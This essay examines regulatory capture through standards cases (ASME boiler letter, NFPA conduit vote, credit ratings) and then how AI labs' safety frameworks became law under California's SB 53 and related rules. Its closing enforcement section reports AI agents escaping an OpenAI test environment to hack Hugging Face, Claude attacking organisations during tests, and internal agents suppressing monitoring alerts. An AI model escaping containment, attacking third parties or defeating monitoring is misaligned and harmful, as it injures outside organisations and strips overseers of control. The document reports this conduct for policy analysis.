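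An essay in ProMarket argues that "as a rule" is far too strong, and that seems right. The federal grain dust rule went further than the industry's own standard and cost elevator operators money. A few striking examples also can't show how often regulators behave this way.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in a 2013 volume on preventing capture. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes their definition, under which regulation must be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." An industry can therefore benefit from a rule without having captured the regulator.

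OSHA's treatment of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) shows how much the last condition matters. OSHA's early rules favored UL over its competitors for years, but UL did not oppose removing its name from them, so most of the delay in doing so looks like neglect. The case for capture is stronger after 1994, when UL opposed a rival laboratory in court. The SEC's 1975 rule on brokers' capital is weak evidence that the rating agencies captured the SEC, because the known requests for ratings came from brokers and their lawyers.

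Anyone applying the test also needs a way to decide what the public interest was. Another ProMarket essay suggests comparing a regulator's decisions with what the legislature intended, since courts already do this. It adds that too few studies distinguish between departures from that intent caused by industry pressure and those with other causes. Moss and Carpenter conclude that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional," so it makes more sense to ask how far an industry moved a particular rule than whether it controls the agency.

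### A letter from the boiler committee

Capture of a standards body is sometimes easier to prove, because a single decision may be enough and the people who made it can testify. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), a firm's vice president had helped write a question to a standards body and, indirectly, the answer.

Forty-six states had adopted the boiler code published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The code required a device that shut off the fuel when the water in a heating boiler got too low, because a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a small competitor, Hydrolevel, began selling one that acted after a short delay, because water in a boiler surges and bubbles and can seem low for a moment when it is not. In early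 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. What followed took only a few steps:

1. James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company.
2. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to draw a negative answer, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it.
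3. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as they routinely did. Hardin could answer without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as "unofficial."
4. Hardin wrote that a delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. An ASME employee signed the reply and sent it on ASME's stationery without checking it.
5. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

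Hardin's answer was wrong as engineering. If water in a boiler never falls faster than an inch a minute and the device waits 30 seconds, the water drops at most half an inch during the delay. A device mounted an inch above the danger line would still act in time.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME's committee replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the original letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. ASME investigated after *The Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, and found that all its officials had acted properly. James's part in drafting the question became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold everything for salvage value except its lawsuit.

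McDonnell & Miller and Hardin's employer settled for $725,000 and $75,000 respectively. The Supreme Court upheld the finding that ASME was also liable, by six votes to three, although ASME had gained nothing from the scheme. The majority reasoned that customers had believed the letter because it appeared to come from ASME, and that only ASME could supervise the people who spoke in its name. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to avoid learning what its committees did.

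Justice Powell pointed out in his dissent that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that a single fraudulent answer had led to a judgment of more than $7 million. The appeals court had already ordered the damages recalculated. Powell feared ASME might stop answering questions. Instead, ASME began publishing its written answers for subscribers and issuing corrections, so that a competitor could see an unfavorable interpretation and challenge it.

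The evidence in this case was unusually good. In a memo, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James because of his skill at influencing code-writing bodies, which the executive called a "planned strategy." A firm that put less in writing could do the same thing and leave very little evidence.

### A packed meeting on plastic pipe

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which now publishes the National Electrical Code, had much better safeguards than ASME. Expert panels reviewed each proposed change, and no single interest could hold more than a third of a panel's seats, according to the Second Circuit's *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987). But whichever members came to the annual meeting made the final decision, and anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

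Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. Almost all of it was steel in 1978, when Carlon, a division of Indian Head, asked NFPA to approve a flexible plastic version that it said was cheaper to install. The panel first refused, then changed its mind in December 1979 after more fact-finding and demonstrations. The plastic raised a real safety concern because it could give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

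Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the May 1980 meeting with new members, and together they recruited 230 people. Allied recruited 155 of them, including sales agents, employees of divisions that sold no electrical products, and a sales director's wife. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 in expenses. Group leaders directed the voters with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and none of the recruits spoke in the debate.

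Members at the meeting voted 394 to 390 to send the proposal back to the panel. Without the 230 recruits, the steel side would have lost by about 390 to 164. Carlon appealed to NFPA's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them.

Carlon's parent company sued, and a jury awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The jury also found that Allied had acted partly because it sincerely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. The trial judge threw out the verdict because antitrust law lets firms lobby the government together, even when they want to hurt a competitor. He reasoned that NFPA was much like a legislature because so many states and cities adopted the electrical code.

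The appeals court restored the award, and the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The public cannot vote out the competing members of a private association as it can legislators. The appeals court also objected that nobody could say how many governments would have to adopt a code before its author counted as a legislature. The Supreme Court limited its ruling to firms that help make a decision in which they have a stake. Allied could still lobby city councils, or present accurate evidence about fumes to NFPA. Justice White objected in dissent that people who helped write safety codes would now face antitrust suits over them.

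NFPA later closed most of the loophole that Allied had used. Under a conduct guide that NFPA (1994) adopted six years after the ruling, members should not arrange for people with no genuine interest in the organization to attend and swing a vote. The guide doesn't mention the case, but its wording fits it closely. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *What happens in Vegas stays in Vegas…(well, not this time)* reports that voters must now have been members for 180 days. That rule would probably have stopped the steel companies, because new voters would have had to join by about November 1979, before the panel had approved the plastic.

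Floor votes also matter less. At its 2024 meeting, NFPA told members that their votes were recommendations to its Standards Council, which makes the final decision based on the whole record.

### Mortgage securities built to fit a grade

The rating agencies published their methods, so banks could benefit from them without a seat on any committee. Publishing served a good purpose by letting a bank check a planned security before asking for a rating, as manufacturers checked their products against UL's standards. But a bank could also search for the riskiest loans that would still earn the rating it wanted.

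To create a mortgage security, a bank buys thousands of home loans and sells investors slices of the income. The lowest slice takes the first losses. In a $100 million pool with $20 million in the lower slices, the $80 million top slice loses nothing until losses pass 20 percent. The rating agency decides how much protection the top slice needs for a AAA grade. The bank makes more money if that amount is small, because it can sell more of the pool as AAA, which brings the highest prices.

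Michael Lewis describes one way of doing this in *The Big Short* (2010), his account of investors who bet against these securities. The agencies looked at the average credit score of a pool's borrowers and accepted an average of about 615. A bank could reach that average with borrowers who all scored near 615, or with equal numbers scoring 550 and 680. Suppose that 5 percent of borrowers scoring 680 default, 12 percent of those scoring 615, and 30 percent of those scoring 550. The uniform pool then has a default rate of 12 percent, and the mixed pool 17.5 percent. The agencies also considered other information, so this trick can explain only part of the errors.

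Banks also repackaged the slices that were hard to sell. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pooled the lower-rated slices of many mortgage securities and divided the income again, and most of the CDO could be rated AAA. Suppose a CDO holds ten bonds that each have a 5 percent chance of failing, and its top slice loses money only if at least four fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 1,000. If one nationwide fall in house prices would sink all ten, it is 1 in 20. The rating therefore depended heavily on an assumption about how closely the failures were linked, and the agencies had little data on that from a national housing slump.

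Rules that relied on credit ratings made the riskier securities attractive to buyers too. For example, one AAA bond might pay 5 percent and another 7 percent because investors think the second could fail in a severe recession. A bank could buy $100 million of either one with $1.6 million of its shareholders' money and borrow the rest at 5 percent.

| | Bond paying 5% | Bond paying 7% |
|---|---|---|
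| Capital the rule requires | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Interest earned in a year | $5 million | $7 million |
| Cost of borrowing | $4.92 million | $4.92 million |
| Left for shareholders | $80,000 | $2.08 million |

Suppose that the 7 percent bond loses 40 percent of its value one year in twenty, and the other never does. The extra interest over twenty years is $40 million, equal to the loss, so on average the bonds are equally good investments. But the shareholders collect the extra $2 million in each good year. In the bad year they can lose little more than their stake, and the bank's lenders, or the government if it has insured them, bear most of the $40 million.

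Investors seem to respond to this incentive. In *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (2015), Becker and Ivashina studied American insurance companies, whose capital requirements depend on the grades of their bonds. Among corporate bonds with the same grade, insurers tended to hold those with higher yields, which the market considered riskier. The tendency was strongest at insurers short of capital.

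Moody's gave AAA grades to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83 percent of that year's total, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis. A Senate subcommittee found in 2011 that the rating agencies had downgraded to junk more than 90 percent of the AAA subprime securities from 2006 and 2007.

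Downgrades greatly overstate how much investors lost. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) followed privately issued mortgage securities through 2013 and found that those originally rated AAA lost 2.3 percent on average, and that the subprime ones lost less than the rest. That is still a poor result for a grade that is supposed to mean almost no risk, and CDOs built from lower-rated slices did much worse.

The rating agency's own judgment added to the problem created by banks' clever designs. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), Griffin and Tang compared the grades of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's main model. The agency had often given AAA grades to more of a CDO than its model supported. It later downgraded these adjusted deals more severely than the others. If the adjustments had been justified, those deals should have done at least as well.

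### The argument against issuer-pays

The usual explanation for such generosity is issuer-pays, the arrangement in which the party being rated pays the rater. The argument has five premises:

1. The issuer chooses which agencies to hire and pays their fees.
2. The issuer saves money if the grade is higher.
3. The issuer can find out roughly what grade to expect and take the deal to another agency if it is too low.
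4. An agency that loses the deal loses real money.
5. Investors cannot quickly tell that a grade is too generous, or they have reasons to buy the bond anyway.

If all five conditions hold, an agency that stays strict loses business to one that doesn't, and grades drift upward even if no one takes a bribe.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third and fourth apply much better to mortgage securities than to ordinary corporate bonds. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so no single one matters much to Moody's, but a small group of banks arranged most of the mortgage deals and brought new ones every month. Moody's revenue from rating such complex products rose from about $200 million in 2000 to almost $900 million in 2006, more than two-fifths of its total. The fifth premise is plausible because defaults are rare and come late, and because a buyer that needs AAA bonds to satisfy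 a rule may not want a stricter agency either. By contrast, the insurers who relied on UL's label had a reason to want strict testing, because they had to pay for fire damage.

The best evidence for the conclusion comes from the early 1970s, when Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors. S&P switched to charging issuers in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's before the switch and about the same afterward. They rose only for bonds that would bring S&P larger fees or that had weaker credit, where the temptation to raise grades was greatest. Payment therefore affected the grades, though S&P might conceivably have been too strict before. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department and a group of states,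 and acknowledged that it had considered its relationships with issuers when deciding whether to update its CDO model.

Defenders of the agencies answer that reputation keeps agencies honest. An agency with $2 billion in yearly revenue would be foolish to risk it for a $500,000 fee, because issuers pay only for grades that investors believe. Covitz and Harrison tested this in 2003 with about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. If the agencies had been protecting their customers, they would have been slow to downgrade the most important ones. Covitz and Harrison found no sign of such delays and concluded that reputation was the stronger motive.

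Their data covered company bonds before the mortgage boom, and the fourth premise was weak during the boom. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) showed with a mathematical model that reputation disciplines an agency only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. Once those products dominate, an agency may do better by building a good reputation and then exploiting it to inflate grades. The agencies also had less to lose than the defense implies, because all three inflated their grades at about the same time and investors had nowhere else to go.

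A better defense is that the grades still distinguished safer deals from riskier ones. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (2010), found that between 2001 and 2007 the agencies gave high grades to a smaller share of a deal when its mortgages were riskier. But the study also found that the agencies' standards slipped between early 2005 and mid-2007, so a given grade came to mean more risk than before.

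Whether the ranking is enough depends on how someone uses the grade. An investor choosing between an A bond and a BBB bond mainly needs the ranking to be right, but a capital rule depends on an accurate default rate for each grade. If AAA bonds default 5 percent of the time, A bonds 15 percent and BBB bonds 40 percent, the ranking is correct, but a bank that holds capital as if AAA bonds never defaulted can still fail.

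Changing who pays would probably not be enough, because investors who need high grades to satisfy a rule want the same thing as the issuer.

### How to tell capture from expertise

The people who know most about boilers usually work for companies that make or insure them, so having industry employees on a committee is weak evidence of capture. Their sincerity is also a poor test, since the jury found that Allied's managers had subverted the process even though they partly believed what they said about plastic conduit.

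Their conduct is more revealing, because someone with an honest technical objection normally wants the other side to hear it. James hid his part in the boiler letter, and the steel companies' voters said nothing during the debate. In a joint brief in the conduit case, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that giving a standards body accurate technical information about a competitor's product would generally be lawful.

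Another test is whether the objection supports the whole rule. A delay is dangerous only if the device sits too low in the boiler, so it did not justify condemning every device with a delay. The worry about toxic fumes mainly concerned tall buildings, but the steel companies kept plastic out of the code for buildings of every height. NFPA approved plastic for buildings under three stories in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987. The 1984 limit is what one would expect from people who took the fumes seriously and had no financial interest in steel.

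Prices can reveal problems with a measure such as a credit rating. When two bonds with the same grade pay 5 and 7 percent, investors evidently think the bonds differ in a way the grade doesn't reflect, though part of the gap may only mean that one bond is harder to sell. Results just above a threshold are also worth checking, because a firm designing to the measure would aim there.

Many cases remain hard to judge. In its *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026), the National Fire Sprinkler Association told its members how to vote on two motions at NFPA's June 2026 meeting. It supported requiring sprinklers in buildings converted into small care homes, and opposed dropping a rule that requires them in apartment buildings offering trash collection from hallways. Both positions would increase sprinkler sales. But the association published its reasons, and there is an obvious case for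 protecting people who need help getting out of a burning building. Fire records and cost estimates from someone who doesn't sell sprinklers would be better evidence of whether the rules are worthwhile than the association's motives.

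## How AI labs' safety frameworks moved into law

AI labs wrote their first safety rules without needing anyone's vote, unlike the sprinkler association, which had to win votes in a body it did not control before its preferences could become a rule. Legislators later built laws around the labs' documents.

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI lab states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Since January 2026 a California law has required the largest labs to publish one and follow it, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed related laws. The labs still decide most of what they commit to in their frameworks.

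### One threshold and the response to it

OpenAI calls its framework the *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with thresholds called High and Critical in each area. A model reaches High in the first area if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then works through these steps:

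1. It runs automated tests for warning signs and studies the model more closely where the results call for it.
2. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises whether the model has reached the threshold.
3. If it has, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing the model. At Critical, it needs safeguards during development too.
4. The safety group reviews the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders decide on the release, and a committee of the board oversees them.

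In July 2025 OpenAI applied the High threshold to ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice build a weapon. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring conversations about biology.

A framework like OpenAI's is only partly a standard in the sense used here. An outsider can check that the company ran its tests and held its reviews, but the most important decision, whether it has sufficiently minimized a risk, depends on OpenAI's own judgment. No instrument can check that decision the way a thermometer can check a hamburger's 155°F limit.

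### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level matched a degree of capability with a set of precautions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not prepare adequate precautions before a model reached the next level. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

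OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

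Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By late 2025, METR counted twelve with published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signers that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The commitments gave nobody the power to penalize a company that missed the deadline.

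### How closely the labs copied one another

The first three frameworks had the same structure but different contents.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | AI Safety Levels | Risk ratings from low to critical | Critical Capability Levels |
| Dangers tracked | Catastrophic misuse and autonomous behavior | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy | Autonomy, biosecurity, cyberattacks, AI research |
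| New tests after effective computing power grows | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | No release above medium risk, no further development above high | Hold release or development, or take other precautions |

Effective computing power counts better training methods as well as more hardware. If a lab increased it a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule would trigger six rounds of tests along the way, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two, so the labs evidently did not adopt a common threshold.

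Some of the resemblance comes from a shared adviser, METR. When Anthropic announced its policy, it thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for originating the approach.

Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best practices on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Since this is well above the best single score, the labs evidently had not copied one another closely, and each framework had strengths that the others lacked. Even the combination fell well short of what the researchers wanted.

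The labs also wrote similar exceptions for competition. Anthropic's October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements in a similar situation, though it promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Two firms facing the same competitors could have thought of this independently, so the similarity doesn't prove copying.

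### What California requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

According to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The statute's phrase "multiple-tiered thresholds" describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's scales. Legislators left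 out the conditions under which a lab would stop, which METR had found in several frameworks.

A large developer must also:

- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with its reasons within 30 days
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
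- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers
- make no materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework

The law firm Davis Polk points out that SB 53 is more than a disclosure law, because a developer takes on a new legal risk with every practice it describes. The National Law Review explains that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and that only the attorney general can sue for it.

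SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the law's definition but not OpenAI's, so a lab could not comply with the law just by renaming its old framework.

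In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and it continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The framework has legal force, but the better-known policy, which contained the promise to pause, probably does not.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows it closely. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers.

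Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and imposes similar duties. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The European Union's AI Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models four duties. They must test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. In July 2025 independent experts working for the European Commission finished a code of practice, an optional way for providers to show that they meet those duties. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to:

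- write a framework and give the Commission's AI Office access to it, though the public may see only a summary
- decide in advance what level of each systemic risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are within those limits
- assess four risks in every case, namely weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation
- report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten

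The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or order its removal from the European market. A company with revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million. Reaching that total in California would take 600 violations at the maximum penalty.

### A duty to follow a plan and a duty to be safe

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the later bill as much narrower and "very light-touch." The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an early version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the enacted version does not require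 them.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's.

The result is management-based regulation with very little control over what the plan says. Suppose lab A promises not to release a model until outside testers have spent 1,000 hours trying and failing to get weapons instructions from it. Lab B promises to "take appropriate measures" against misuse. Each releases a model after 600 hours of testing. Lab A has broken California law and lab B probably has not, although they tested their models equally well.

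Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 requires little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. That is a little harsh, since the law also requires developers to cover all ten topics and report incidents. But a lab can reduce its legal risk by making less specific promises.

Europe comes closer to imposing a duty to be safe, because the AI Act itself requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. A company that follows the code sets its own limits, but the Commission can decide they are too loose. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, licensed outside bodies would assess whether a framework is adequate (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Frontier Act*, 2026).

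### Labs that refuse or break a framework

Meta refused to sign the European code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act, which requires providers that don't sign the code to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Official standards under Article 40 work the same way. Staying out of the code means extra work and scrutiny for a company, but refusing to comply with the Act could get it shut out of the European market.

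SB 53 does not let California take a lab's product off the market. A developer with $500 million in revenue that openly refused to publish a framework would risk a penalty of $1 million, or 0.2 percent of its revenue, for each violation. Under the definition used here, SB 53 is legally mandatory but only weakly binding, unless violations accumulate or customers start to care about them.

The first accusation that a lab had broken its own framework came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives its overseers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and the ability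 to work alone for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

Nolan (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as "confident in our compliance" with the law. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. That criticism is fair, but it also shows how hard such a case would be to win, because OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it and then explained what it had meant, and a prosecutor would have to prove that explanation wrong. California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

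### Anthropic rewrites its policy

A lab can avoid breaking its safety framework by revising it first. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the third safety level in its Responsible Scaling Policy, eight days before it first applied that level to a model. The revised standard no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.

The larger change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that commitment and separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. Under the new text, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it led the field and believed the risk of catastrophe was significant.

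Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added a public roadmap of safety goals, regular reports on its models' risks, and rules for outside review of some of those reports. In some respects, this let outsiders learn more than before about what the company was doing.

Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. It said that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also said the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that it had hoped for. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead," according to Semafor.

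It is plausible that a pause by one lab would not stop the others, and that a lab that fell far behind would lose influence over how they behaved. But this argument would justify dropping any safety promise that puts a lab at a competitive disadvantage, and people most need labs to keep those promises. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic concluded it had broken its commitments. Some also concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth much. Chris Painter of METR was less accusatory, telling *TIME* that Anthropic seemed to be moving into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what the models could do.

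On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), reports that the statement accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organizers also cited Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so it is hard to know how many objected to the broken pledge in particular.

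Removing the pledge probably did not violate SB 53, since Anthropic had filed its legal promises in a different document. Even if the law had covered the policy, it would only have required Anthropic to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, and Anthropic published both immediately. No insurer, customer or regulator had made the pledge a condition of anything. The change drew criticism, but the share sale went ahead.

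METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework since 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision is not bad in itself, since the technology is changing quickly, but anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its word has to work out which version applied at the time.

### Studies of how well labs keep their promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023. Those promises came before most safety frameworks and were more general. The average company earned a little over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

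The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a lab with excellent but secret security would score zero, while one that described mediocre security at length might do well. The low scores on model weights may partly reflect companies' reluctance to explain their security in public. Still, a promise that outsiders cannot check does little to reassure them, even if the company keeps it.

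The study by Stelling and colleagues has a different limit, because it judged the quality of the written frameworks and not whether the labs followed them. To score compliance reliably, researchers would need access to internal test results and release decisions from several labs, which no outside researcher has had.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Most official action so far followed incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an OpenAI testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California says hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations.

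| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| August | California's attorney general opens a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack |
| September 29 | The attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| September 30 | Press reports describe a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and other developers |
| October | The EU's AI Office sends formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |
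| November 12 | Four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic |

The two lawsuits rely on older laws. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by promising secure testing and constant oversight but failing to follow its own internal policies. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

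OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested either side's account.

The definitions in SB 53 may explain why the state turned to older laws. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face are not known to have hurt anyone. A model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, which comes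 closer to that definition.

The remedies also differ. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 fully penalized violations would equal the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. A court may find far more than 400 if a company misled many customers, and it can also order the company to change its practices. A claim under this law resembles the Federal Trade Commission's case against GeoCities over the company's privacy promises.

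SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue, so the advocacy groups had little choice but to sue under another law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders against five labs and cites attempts by their agents to enter a university's digital library and an Australian government health database.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so new duties of that kind would mostly fall on OpenAI and its largest competitors. That weakens one selfish reason a large company can have to favor rules, which is that smaller competitors would find them expensive.

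OpenAI and Anthropic first gave documents to the EU's AI Office voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The questions covered outside evaluation, monitoring of model use, and security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot escape. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

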